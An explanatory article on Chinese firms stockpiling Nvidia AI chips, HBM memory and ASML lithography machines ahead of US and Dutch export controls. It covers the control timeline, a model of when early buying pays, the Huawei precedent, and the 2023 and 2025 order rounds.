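# Chinese stockpiling of AI chips and lithography tools ahead of US export controls

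## The goods, the export controls and their dates

Between 2023 and early 2025, Chinese companies bought large quantities of AI hardware shortly before the United States and the Netherlands restricted its sale. They bought chips from the American company Nvidia, the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing circuits on silicon. An export control is a government rule that bans selling certain goods abroad or requires a licence for each sale. Stockpiling means that buyers purchase more than they currently need in case a later control or other disruption cuts off supply.

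Some observers take this buying as a sign that Chinese firms expected transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Others think the firms had no special belief about AI and bought early as a hedge, because they needed the goods for ordinary business and expected another control. According to *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023), the White House feared that China's leader, Xi Jinping, might be stockpiling chips ahead of an invasion of Taiwan, where Nvidia has its most advanced chips made.

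A single large order can fit all of these explanations. Telling them apart depends partly on what the goods do and how long they stay useful. It also depends partly on dates, because a buyer can only be responding to a coming control if they had some reason to expect one.

### From lithography machine to accelerator

An accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models. This work consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator performs many thousands of the multiplications at once. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 are accelerators, released in that order. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators working together, so how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast each one calculates.

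Making an accelerator begins with lithography. A DUV machine shines deep ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light changes the coating where it falls, other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength about fourteen times shorter, and print the finest patterns. ASML is the only company that makes them and has never sold one to China. A factory without EUV can still print fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV machine, at higher cost and with more defects. But DUV machines can also make mature-node chips, the coarser kind used in cars, appliances and industrial equipment, so an order for one is weak evidence by itself of a plan to make AI chips.

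The factory then cuts the wafer into dies. A die is the bare piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. An H100's die measures about eight square centimetres. It calculates very fast but holds little data, so stacks of memory chips mounted beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply it with data. In the last step, called packaging, a company joins the die and several HBM stacks on a common base.

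The Bureau of Industry and Security is the US Commerce Department agency that writes most American export controls. When it restricted HBM, it explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that a faster processor cannot reach its full capability without a matching rise in memory speed. It added that Chinese-designed accelerators relied on imported HBM. A company can store dies and memory separately and package them later, but a stock of either is of little use for AI without a matching stock of the other.

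Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares stocks of different AI chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total rated 8-bit computing speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second against about 1,979 trillion for the H100, so one H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100-equivalent. The unit ignores memory. The H20's memory delivers data somewhat faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can answer users. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates what a stock of H20s can do in that kind of work.

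The goods lose value at very different rates. A lithography machine works for decades with maintenance and spare parts. An accelerator can also run for years, but it loses much of its value within a few because Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year, and each one does more calculation for the same money and electricity. Dies and HBM stacks don't deteriorate in storage, but they go out of date with the generation of design they belong to. Taking a DUV machine two years early ties up a factory's capital, but a company that leaves accelerators in their boxes for two years also loses a good part of what it paid for them.

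### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict a product by publishing a rule or by writing to tell a company that a named product now needs a licence. The second method gives buyers almost no warning, and Washington used it for the first limits on Nvidia's accelerators. The government notified Nvidia on 26 August 2022, with immediate effect for the A100 and the forthcoming H100, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Nvidia disclosed the notice on 31 August (Fortune, 2022), and the general rule followed in October.

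The table lists the main controls and the later reversals. The first-reports column gives the earliest prominent public sign of each measure, though well-connected buyers may have known sooner.

| Measure | Goods affected | First reported as likely | Announced | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of October 2022 | A100, H100 and comparable accelerators; equipment for making advanced chips | 31 August 2022, when Nvidia disclosed the notice | 7 October 2022 | A100 and H100: 26 August 2022, by notice. Rule: 7 October for equipment, 21 October for chips |
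| Dutch licensing rule | ASML's more advanced DUV machines | January 2023 | 8 March 2023 in outline; full text 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| US rule of October 2023 | A800, H800 and other accelerators above new thresholds | June 2023 | 17 October 2023 | Planned for 17 November 2023; 23 October for Nvidia's main data-centre chips |
| US rule of December 2024 | HBM sold separately from a processor; further chipmaking equipment | July 2024 for HBM | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024, with compliance on HBM due by 31 December |
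| US licence requirement of April 2025 | H20 and chips with similar bandwidth | January 2025 | Notice to Nvidia on 9 April 2025; public on 15 April | 9 April 2025 |
| US reversal of July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again under licence | Little public warning | 14 July 2025 | First licences in August 2025 |
| US permission for the H200 | H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | November 2025 | 8 December 2025 | Case-by-case review from January 2026; first licences in February 2026 |

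Several of these measures took effect in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists 7, 12 and 21 October as effective dates. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2022), the controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on the 7th, those on support by Americans for certain Chinese chip factories on the 12th, and those on accelerators and supercomputers on the 21st. After the Dutch rule took effect, ASML could still ship some of the machines until the end of 2023 under licences it already held.

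The names of the chips keep changing because Nvidia designs new versions to fit the technical thresholds. The 2022 rule covered fast chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (law firm Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*). Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with connections below that limit. In October 2023 the Bureau replaced the connection-speed test with "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was 4,800. An H800 reaches roughly 15,800 (1,979 times 8), so slower connections no longer exempted it. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the affected products.

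Nvidia then built the H20, which scores about 2,370. The licence requirement of April 2025 was based on bandwidth instead of this score. It covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia reported in its filing that the government imposed the requirement because of a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that officials made it indefinite on 14 April.

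The Bureau restricted HBM stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the data a stack moves per second divided by the area it covers. A stack that moves 460 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of 4.2, and the Bureau said every stack then in production exceeded the limit. The restriction applied only to memory sold on its own. Stacks packaged with a processor fell under the rules for the finished chip, which in December 2024 still allowed the sale of the H20 with its HBM.

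The United States permitted H200 sales to China under an arrangement that routed the chips through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington issued new export rules, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

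Stockpiling is possible because buyers can expect a control before it takes effect. When some companies asked for more time to adapt to the 2022 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. The bureau allowed 30 days before most of the 2023 rule took effect, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that the government told Nvidia on 23 October, six days after the announcement, that the limits on its data-centre chips already applied.

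Shortening the official notice period does little to reduce the warning buyers get from earlier press reports. The time from the first press reports to the date of effect was about seven months for the Dutch rule, four months for the A800 and H800 controls, five months for the HBM deadline and ten weeks for the H20 requirement. Only the A100 and H100 limits of 2022 came with no real public warning. The Dutch rule took longest because Washington needed the Dutch government to act, and that government had to negotiate, inform parliament and publish a regulation.

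Buyers could also anticipate new controls before the press reported them. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 to fall just outside the 2022 limits, so anyone who took the aim of those limits seriously could guess that a revision would cover both chips. The same reasoning applied to the H20 after October 2023. It is therefore hard to set a date before which a large order could not have been a hedge against new controls.

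### Orders, deliveries, imports and installed chips

Reports of Chinese buying often conflate orders, deliveries, imports and installed equipment. An order is a request that the customer may still change, sometimes for goods that the seller will supply a year later. A delivery is a shipment that the seller has made and can count as revenue. An import is a good that has crossed the Chinese border and entered the customs figures. Installed equipment means chips running in data centres and lithography machines working in factories.

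The gap between orders and deliveries is widest just before a ban. Lead times for Nvidia's products have at times exceeded 12 months, longer than any of the warning periods above, so a company that ordered at the first rumour could still have missed the deadline. Fortune (2023), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said that in the autumn of 2023 Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for the year and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before mid-November. The government then brought the deadline forward. Nvidia (2025) similarly reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter before the new H20 requirement and a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship. An order total that includes the unshipped chips reflects demand but overstates what customers received.

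A sale to a Chinese company does not always bring a chip into China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that when the first H200s arrived in August 2026, each buyer's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, where Beijing was limiting imports. Customs data are also incomplete. Accelerators may enter inside complete servers, which are recorded under another heading, and Hong Kong keeps separate trade statistics. Smuggled chips can be missing from both the customs record and the seller's account of its Chinese sales.

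The last difference, between imported and installed goods, is the closest measure of a stockpile. Under the December 2024 rule, a chipmaking tool already exported to a warehouse could later move to the factory the buyer had intended it for, and the move did not count as a new transfer needing a licence. Equipment could therefore arrive before a deadline and be put into use long after it. There is evidence that some accelerators were installed without a long delay. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, stated that the Chinese internet company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Chips that go straight into service may still have been bought early for fear of a ban, but they are not held in reserve. Chinese companies seldom publish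 how many accelerators they have running, so most estimates of their stockpiles start from orders or deliveries and rely on assumptions about how many are in use.

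## What buying ahead of a ban can reveal about a buyer's beliefs

A company that may lose access to a chip can buy extra stock now or wait. The extra stock is partly wasted if no ban comes, but waiting is expensive if one does. Buying early makes sense when the expected cost of waiting is higher than the expected waste. Because this depends partly on how likely a ban is, an early purchase alone is weak evidence of what the buyer believes about AI.

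### The decision to buy one extra chip

Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy one more chip than it needs today. Let p be the probability the company assigns to a ban coming before it would otherwise have bought the chip. If the ban comes, having the chip saves the company s compared with smuggling one in, using a weaker substitute or going without. If no ban comes, the company loses h by buying early. For accelerators, h is mostly the value the chip loses while it sits unused, plus interest on the money tied up.

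Buying early pays when the expected saving exceeds the expected loss:

p·s > (1−p)·h

This is the same as p > h/(s+h), so each buyer has a threshold probability above which it should buy.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a cloud-computing firm has ordinary commercial uses for the chip, with s = $8,000 and h = $3,000. Its threshold is 3,000/11,000, or 27%. Another firm expects transformative AI and thinks computing power will soon be worth far more, so it sets s at $80,000. With the same h, its threshold is 3,000/83,000, or 3.6%.

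Now suppose both firms put the chance of a ban at 70%. The hedging firm expects to gain $5,600 − $900 = $4,700 from buying early, and the firm that expects transformative AI expects to gain $56,000 − $900 = $55,100. The second gain is almost twelve times as large, but both firms buy. They would act differently only if they put the chance of a ban between 3.6% and 27%.

How much an early purchase reveals about a firm's beliefs depends mainly on how many hedging firms would have made it too. The likelihood ratio expresses how much an observer should learn from the purchase. It is the probability of the purchase under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that firms expecting transformative AI buy early with probability 0.95 and hedging firms with probability 0.85, which gives a ratio of about 1.12. An observer who began with a 10% probability that a given firm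 expected transformative AI, or odds of 1 to 9, would multiply those odds by 1.12 and reach a probability of 11%. If only 20% of hedging firms bought early, the same purchase would raise the probability from 10% to about 35%.

Economists know this problem from other settings. They usually infer what people want and expect from what they choose, but Manski (2004) pointed out in *Measuring Expectations* that many combinations of wants and expectations can lead to the same choice. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people value fairness. Manski calculated the best offer for six types of proposer, pairing selfish or fair preferences with three sets of expectations about which offers the responder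 would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four care only about their own money.

In the chip example, s reflects what the buyer wants and p reflects what it expects from Washington. A firm with p = 70% and s = $8,000 has an expected saving of $5,600, as does a firm with p = 7% and s = $80,000. Both should buy. Manski recommends asking people for the probabilities they assign to future events, but a company that fears a ban has little reason to publish such a number, so outsiders must look for other features of the purchase that depend on s.

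### How much the quantity adds

The number of chips a company buys should be better evidence of its beliefs than whether it bought any. A company puts its first extra chips to their best uses, so each further chip is worth a little less to it. It should keep buying until the saving on the next chip no longer outweighs the risk of holding it.

Suppose the saving per chip falls by $1,000 with every 10,000 chips a firm buys. At p = 70% and h = $3,000, the next chip is worth buying if it saves more than about $1,290. The hedging firm, whose saving starts at $8,000 per chip, stops after about 67,000 chips, while the firm that expects transformative AI starts at $80,000 and stops after about 787,000. An observer who could see how many chips each firm wanted would easily tell them apart.

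Observers can see how many chips each firm got, which may be fewer than it wanted. Nvidia has limited supply and decides how to divide it among its customers. If it allocates 50,000 chips to each of the two firms, both buy 50,000, even if one wanted far more than the other. Budgets also limit purchases. At an assumed price of $12,000 a chip, 787,000 chips would cost $9.4 billion, which few companies can spend on a precaution, whatever they believe.

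Orders are not limited by supply as purchases are, but they can overstate demand, because a customer that expects to receive only part of its order has an incentive to ask for more than it wants. Purchases are most informative when a company stops buying while chips are still available and it could afford more, because the total is then roughly the number it wanted. If a company buys its full allocation, observers can infer only that it wanted at least that many.

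### Importers facing a possible tariff rise

Companies also buy ahead of trade restrictions on goods that have nothing to do with AI. In the 1990s, the US president renewed China's access to ordinary US tariff rates each summer, and Congress then had 60 days to overturn the renewal. Without that access, tariffs on Chinese goods would have risen by about 30 percentage points on average. Congress never ended China's access, but it came close in the early 1990s.

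Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, measured how importers behaved around these decisions. The possible tariff increase varied by product, so they could check whether the most exposed products showed the largest surges. To remove seasonal effects such as Christmas demand for toys, they also compared American imports from China with trade that faced no such threat, including European imports from China. Imports rose before the decision and fell after the renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change, or about 6% for a product that faced a 10% increase. Goods that keep well in storage showed larger swings.

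The economists then estimated how likely importers had thought a tariff rise was. They built a model of companies that pay a fixed cost for each shipment and hold stock because they can't predict demand exactly. They ran it with different probabilities of a tariff rise until the simulated surge matched the real one. The two matched at an average probability of 3.2% a year. An early draft from 2019 by Alessandria and colleagues put it at about 6%, so the estimate is sensitive to details of the analysis, but both figures are small.

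A risk of a few percent was enough to produce a visible surge because moving a shipment forward by a few months costs little. In the rule, h was small, so the threshold was low even for a buyer with an ordinary s. The draft also cites evidence that households stock up before a sales tax increase, and that American companies ran down their stocks of Mexican goods when they knew tariffs were about to fall.

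The same method would not work for chip bans. Alessandria and colleagues could solve for the probability because they knew when the decision would come and how far tariffs would rise, and therefore roughly how much an early purchase would save. A ban has no published rate as a tariff does, and the harm it does to a buyer depends on what the buyer planned to do with the chips, which is in dispute. An observer who sees a surge in chip purchases therefore has one equation with two unknowns, p and s.

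### Huawei's stockpile of 2019 and 2020

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, prepared for an outright ban after seeing Washington sanction ZTE, a Chinese competitor, in 2018. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020) reports that Huawei began buying extra chips at the end of that year, soon after Canada arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, and built up as much as two years' supply of the most important American ones. In May 2019 the United States barred American suppliers from trading with Huawei without permission, and on 15 May 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign chipmakers that use American equipment. Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020) reports that these chipmakers had 120 days to deliver custom chips Huawei had already ordered.

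In its 2019 annual report, Huawei valued its inventories at 167.4 billion yuan (about $23.5 billion), up 73% from 96.5 billion a year earlier, while revenue grew by 19%. If inventories had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have reached about 115 billion yuan, roughly 52 billion less than Huawei held. The 167.4 billion is a year-end balance that includes 52.2 billion yuan of finished products, though press reports often give it as the value of the chip stockpile or as the sum Huawei spent on it in 2019. Raw materials, which are closer to a stock of chips and parts, rose 65%, from 35.4 to 58.5 billion yuan.

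The buying continued in 2020. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told analysts that the year's strategy had been "to stockpile in bulk", and that this was why operations had brought in only 35.2 billion yuan of cash (Xu (2021), in *Moving Forward Through Times of Uncertainty*), down from 91.4 billion in 2019.

Much of this effort went into a single chip for 5G base stations, the radio equipment that connects phones to a network. An October 2020 Bloomberg story, carried by the South African news site TechCentral, reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had shipped more than two million of these chips to Huawei before the September deadline. Although TSMC saw every order, it had trouble telling stockpiling from growth. The orders were so large that its executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand.

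Huawei had less success stockpiling chips for phones. In September 2020 its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the company had enough chips for base stations but that its phones used hundreds of millions of chips a year (Lee 2020, *Huawei has sufficient chips for base stations in stock*). By the following March, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2021) expected the stockpile to run out within two quarters. Phone chips also go out of date sooner. An analyst at Gartner told Caixin that stockpiling made sense for base stations because operators replace them less often than people replace phones.

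The simple rule also leaves out the risk that a stockpile loses value even when the feared ban arrives, for example because the ban cuts off another part that the product needs. Huawei's accounts show how large such losses can be. In 2019 it wrote down 3.8 billion yuan of materials and half-finished products that it might no longer be able to use, compared with 5 million yuan the year before. It set aside a further 4.5 billion yuan for losses on supply contracts after it had to change its purchasing plans.

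Huawei sold AI chips by this time, but its reported stockpiling was for phones and network equipment, and the company described it as a response to American restrictions (Zhou, 2021, *Huawei has enough chips to serve enterprise clients*). Fear of losing its existing business was enough to make a large company spend tens of billions of yuan, start buying months before the first ban and accept a steep fall in cash flow. Stockpiling on this scale by one company might show up in national trade figures, because an analyst cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei’s Chip Stockpiling Bring China’s 2018 Trade Surplus Down?* put Huawei's normal share of world chip demand at 8 to 9%.

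Other Chinese firms followed. Xu said in 2021 that some companies that would never have stockpiled before now held enough chips for three months, six months or longer. Stocks of several months were already common in China before the first limits on Nvidia's accelerators in 2022, so only later purchases well above that level need a special explanation.

### Six tests for telling the explanations apart

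A company might buy ahead of a ban either as a hedge or because it believes in transformative AI. The decision rule and the two precedents suggest six features of a purchase that could distinguish these motives.

| Test | What hedging predicts | What a belief in near-term transformative AI predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Amount relative to commercial need | Enough for several months to about two years of planned business | Far more than current and planned products can use |
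| Who pays | The company, from its revenue and ordinary borrowing | A company, investor or government that doesn't expect ordinary products to cover the cost |
| Timing | A surge after signs of a new control, then a fall | Heavy buying before any sign of a control, continuing when none is expected |
| Type of good | Whatever the existing business uses, especially goods that keep their value | The fastest accelerators available for training, with matching memory and networking equipment |
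| Price premium accepted | Up to the profit from known uses | Well above that profit |
| Behaviour once sales are allowed | Purchases for current needs while the company runs down its stock | Purchases up to the limit of licences and money |

The right-hand column is for a buyer who expects transformative AI while today's chips are still useful. Many people who expect transformative AI think it is decades away, and an accelerator bought now will be obsolete by then. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra $72,000 of saving per chip arises only if transformative AI arrives within the chip's working life, and that the buyer gives this a 5% chance. The expected saving is then $8,000 + 0.05 × $72,000 = $11,600, and the threshold for buying is 21%, compared with 27% for the hedging firm. The tests can detect a belief in near-term transformative AI, but they can't rule out a belief in a longer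 timeline, because a company that is certain AI will transform the world in twenty years can still buy accelerators almost exactly as a hedging company does.

The amount test depends on a good estimate of commercial need, which is hard to make when the AI market is growing so fast. One could compare Chinese buyers with similar companies that face no ban, as the trade economists did with imports from other countries. The big American cloud companies are the natural comparison, but their spending may also reflect a belief in transformative AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as obsessed with a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks) and reports that four American companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. So a Chinese company might spend a smaller share of its revenue than the American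 companies do and still spend more than its ordinary business needs.

State funding shows that the Chinese government cares about chips, but it could have many reasons to. In a debate staged by ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the believer cites China's national chip funds, which date from 2014, and its official goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The sceptic replies that Beijing mostly wanted facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation, and that supporting AI is different from racing towards AGI. The two could agree on how much China spent and still disagree about why. Borrowing is no clearer as evidence of a buyer's beliefs. Huawei increased its debt by 60% in 2019 and gave business continuity as one of its reasons.

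The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing treats everyday uses of AI and advanced research as parts of one strategy, because the uses bring in money and political support while the research opens the path to AGI. If this is right, a company that buys chips for ordinary products and pays for them out of revenue may also be serving a plan to reach AGI, even though the purchase would look like hedging by the tests of amount and payment. Brookings takes nearly the opposite view, that China's AI companies are playing "a different game" from the American ones.

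Timing is most informative for goods that are expensive to hold. The American importers reacted to a risk of about 3%, and Huawei started about five months before the first ban, so an early start alone isn't evidence of unusual beliefs. It is stronger evidence when the goods are accelerators, because they lose value quickly and a hedging company should wait until a ban looks fairly likely. Lithography machines lose value slowly, so a hedging factory can sensibly order one on a faint suspicion. Steady buying in periods when nobody expects a new control would be better evidence than any single surge, provided that it exceeds what the company's products need. A buyer with a long timeline has no reason to stockpile accelerators in such periods, so its purchases would rise and fall with the threat of controls, as a hedging company's do.

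A long timeline also changes which goods are worth buying. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s should care little about today's accelerators and a lot about China's ability to make its own by then, so they should buy lithography machines. But makers of mature-node chips buy DUV machines too, which makes purchases based on this belief hard to distinguish from ordinary demand. Accelerators have fewer other uses, but buyers can only choose from what is on sale. Someone who wanted H100s for training after October 2022 might have settled for H800s or H20s, and a company that only wanted to run a chatbot could have bought the same chips.

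The price test follows from the rule. If the buyer has to pay a premium m above the normal price, buying early is worthwhile only when p·s − (1−p)·h > m. With the earlier numbers and p = 70%, the hedging firm would pay a premium of up to $4,700 per chip, the buyer who sees a 5% chance of transformative AI during the chip's life up to about $7,200, and the firm that expects near-term transformative AI up to $55,100. A premium of $20,000 would therefore be strong evidence if the estimate of ordinary profits were right. That estimate may be too low, because a shortage also raises the rent that a cloud company can charge for its chips. A small premium proves little in either direction, because a firm willing to pay $55,100 extra still pays the market price, which may be only $2,000 above normal.

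Once sales are allowed again, a hedging company should buy less and draw on its stock for a while, as the importers did after each renewal, but only if it trusts the permission to last. If Washington could withdraw it at any time, p stays high and a hedging company keeps buying as much as it can. A refusal to buy is also ambiguous, because the company may have enough chips or its own government may have told it not to import them. A government that expects transformative AI in the long run might keep foreign chips out now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers and can improve.

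An observer could combine the results by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the tests are independent. Suppose that a purchase is large, early and expensive, and that each of these facts is twice as likely if the buyer expects transformative AI. If the facts are independent, their combined ratio is 8, which raises a 10% probability to 47%. But all three may have a single cause, such as the buyer being a rich company whose profitable cloud business is short of chips. In that case they are close to one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, which raises the probability only to 18%.

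## Orders for Nvidia's China-market chips, 2023 to 2025

Chinese internet companies placed two unusually large rounds of orders with Nvidia, one in 2023 for the A800 and related chips and one in early 2025 for the H20. Both times, the US government restricted the chips before Nvidia could deliver all of them. Each round also followed a chatbot breakthrough that gave the companies a commercial reason to want more computing power, so fear of a ban is not the only possible explanation for either.

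### How Nvidia fitted its chips to the rules

Nvidia made each China-market chip by modifying an existing design to reduce the specification that the rules limited at the time. The 2022 rule limited connection speed, so Nvidia cut it in the A800, as Data Center Dynamics reported, and in the H800.

Slow connections between chips do not affect work that fits on one chip, but in training they leave processors idle part of the time, until results arrive from other chips. Engineers can recover some of that time with software that keeps each processor calculating while data is on its way. A skilled customer therefore lost less performance by buying an A800 than the cut in connection speed suggests.

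The October 2023 rule limited computing speed itself. The A800's total processing performance is about 4,990 (624 trillion operations per second times 8 bits), just over the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia kept the H20's at about 2,370 because the rule also had a lower threshold, 2,400, for chips that do a lot of calculation per square millimetre of silicon. Since the rule no longer tested connection speed, Nvidia could give the H20 connections as fast as the H100's, along with faster memory.

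The licence requirement of April 2025 covered memory and connection bandwidth, the two specifications that Nvidia had left high. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company could not further reduce Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100, H800 and H20.

| Chip | Made from | What Nvidia reduced | What stayed high | Control that later covered it |
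|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Connection speed | Computing speed, memory speed | October 2023, based on computing speed |
| H800 | H100 | Connection speed | 8-bit computing speed, memory speed | October 2023, based on computing speed |
| H20 | H100 | Computing speed | Connection speed, memory speed | April 2025, based on bandwidth |

These changes made the H20 suitable for different work from the A800 and H800, which were strong training chips. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that the H20's configuration suits inference (running a trained model to answer users). The newspaper put the H20's power for training at roughly a tenth of the H100's. An order for A800s in 2023 is therefore better evidence that a company wanted to train large models than an order for H20s in 2025.

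### The $5 billion of orders in 2023

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips (reprinted by Today in the Markets as *China’s internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions*). About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s that Nvidia was to deliver in 2023. The other $4 billion was for accelerators due in 2024, which the newspaper did not break down by model. ByteDance had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024, worth about $700 million. Both A800 orders work out at roughly $10,000 a chip. The 100,000 A800s have about the same total computing speed as 32,000 H100s.

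According to the newspaper, the companies rushed to order because they feared that new American rules would cover even Nvidia's weakened chips, and because they expected a general shortage of accelerators, with demand exceeding supply everywhere. OpenAI had released ChatGPT eight months earlier, and each of the four companies was developing or testing its own language models. A Baidu employee said that the company could not train any large language model without Nvidia's chips.

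Employees at several Chinese technology companies told the Financial Times that, in early 2023, most of the country's internet giants had fewer than a few thousand chips suitable for training AI models. ByteDance had since stockpiled at least 10,000 Nvidia chips. A company entering a new business with almost no equipment has to place a large first order even if it expects no ban.

An Nvidia spokesperson described the orders as routine, telling Reuters that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars on data-centre components every year and often order many months in advance. The company's sales at the time partly support this. *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023) reports that China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which had been $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2023. That is about $0.9 to $1.1 billion a quarter, or $3.4 to $4.3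 billion a year. The four companies' $4 billion for 2024 was about as much as all Chinese customers had been spending on Nvidia's data-centre products before the boom. This was a big increase for four buyers, but Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales more than doubled in the same period.

The shortage is a serious alternative to the ban as an explanation because it gives a company the same reason to buy early. The decision rule defined p as the probability of a ban, but p should be the probability that the buyer can't get the chip later for any reason. If a company puts the chance of a ban at 50% and the chance of a severe shortage at 40%, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. The company then buys as if a ban were 70% likely, even though it puts the chance of one at 50%.

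Rising prices also reduce h, the loss from buying early when no ban comes. An Nvidia distributor told the Financial Times that the price of A800s held by distributors had risen by more than 50%. A company that had bought before the rise could have resold any surplus chips at a profit, so its h was negative and buying early made sense even with no chance of a ban. This couldn't last indefinitely, but in the summer of 2023 a model developer told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that supply would stay tight for another one to two years.

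The expected ban helps explain why the companies ordered so much in 2023 for the following year. Qian reported that, according to experts, new controls generally did not apply to confirmed orders. If a company believed this, it could protect its 2024 supply by signing an order in 2023, before it had to store or install any chips. But an early order also secured a place in Nvidia's queue, so a company worried only about the shortage would also have ordered early.

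The new rule in October made no exception for existing contracts, so confirmed orders were not safe, as had been believed. By then, orders for 2024 from Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other large firms exceeded $5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Lim (2023) in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*. In August, the Financial Times had put the 2024 figure at $4 billion. Either the companies ordered at least $1 billion more after August or the Wall Street Journal counted more buyers.

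Together, the two reports describe more than $6 billion of orders. Nvidia had completed only the part due in 2023, about $1 billion, plus whatever 2024 orders it managed to bring forward before the rule took effect. At $10,000 per chip, the $5 billion reported in August would amount to 500,000 A800s, or about 158,000 H100-equivalents, but the portion due in 2023 would be only a fifth of that.

The orders reported in August were also far from all of China's purchases that year. Nvidia (2026) reported $12.3 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China for the fiscal year that ended in late January 2024. That sum includes H800s as well as gaming graphics cards and other products. Tencent had been renting out a cluster of H800s since April 2023, and Alibaba had received thousands. So the August figure overstates what those orders delivered and leaves out other accelerators that Chinese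 companies were receiving at the same time.

Nvidia lost little when the US government stopped the orders. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was allocating its advanced chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere, and that the controls would have no meaningful effect in the near term. If Nvidia could sell the same production capacity elsewhere, the Chinese companies were right to expect a shortage. The 2025 ban cost Nvidia much more because the H20 had no market outside China.

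### At least $16 billion of orders for the H20

Sales figures suggest that any reluctance among Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H20 ended well before DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Epoch AI puts China's total H20 imports between the chip's launch in the first half of 2024 and the ban at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between late January 2025 and the ban, which leaves roughly $13.4 billion for the months before DeepSeek could have had much effect. Heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* gives a later date, reporting that Chinese companies at first spurned Nvidia's export versions and turned to the H20 only after DeepSeek's success.

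The first report of a surge came on 25 February 2025, when Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* cited six people familiar with the matter as saying that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had significantly increased their H20 orders. According to a customer notice a month later attributed to H3C, a large Chinese server maker, the company's H20 stock was nearly gone, new shipments would not arrive until mid-April, and geopolitical tension had made supply uncertain. H3C later denied issuing the notice, according to Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*, so the notice is weak evidence of how scarce the chips were.

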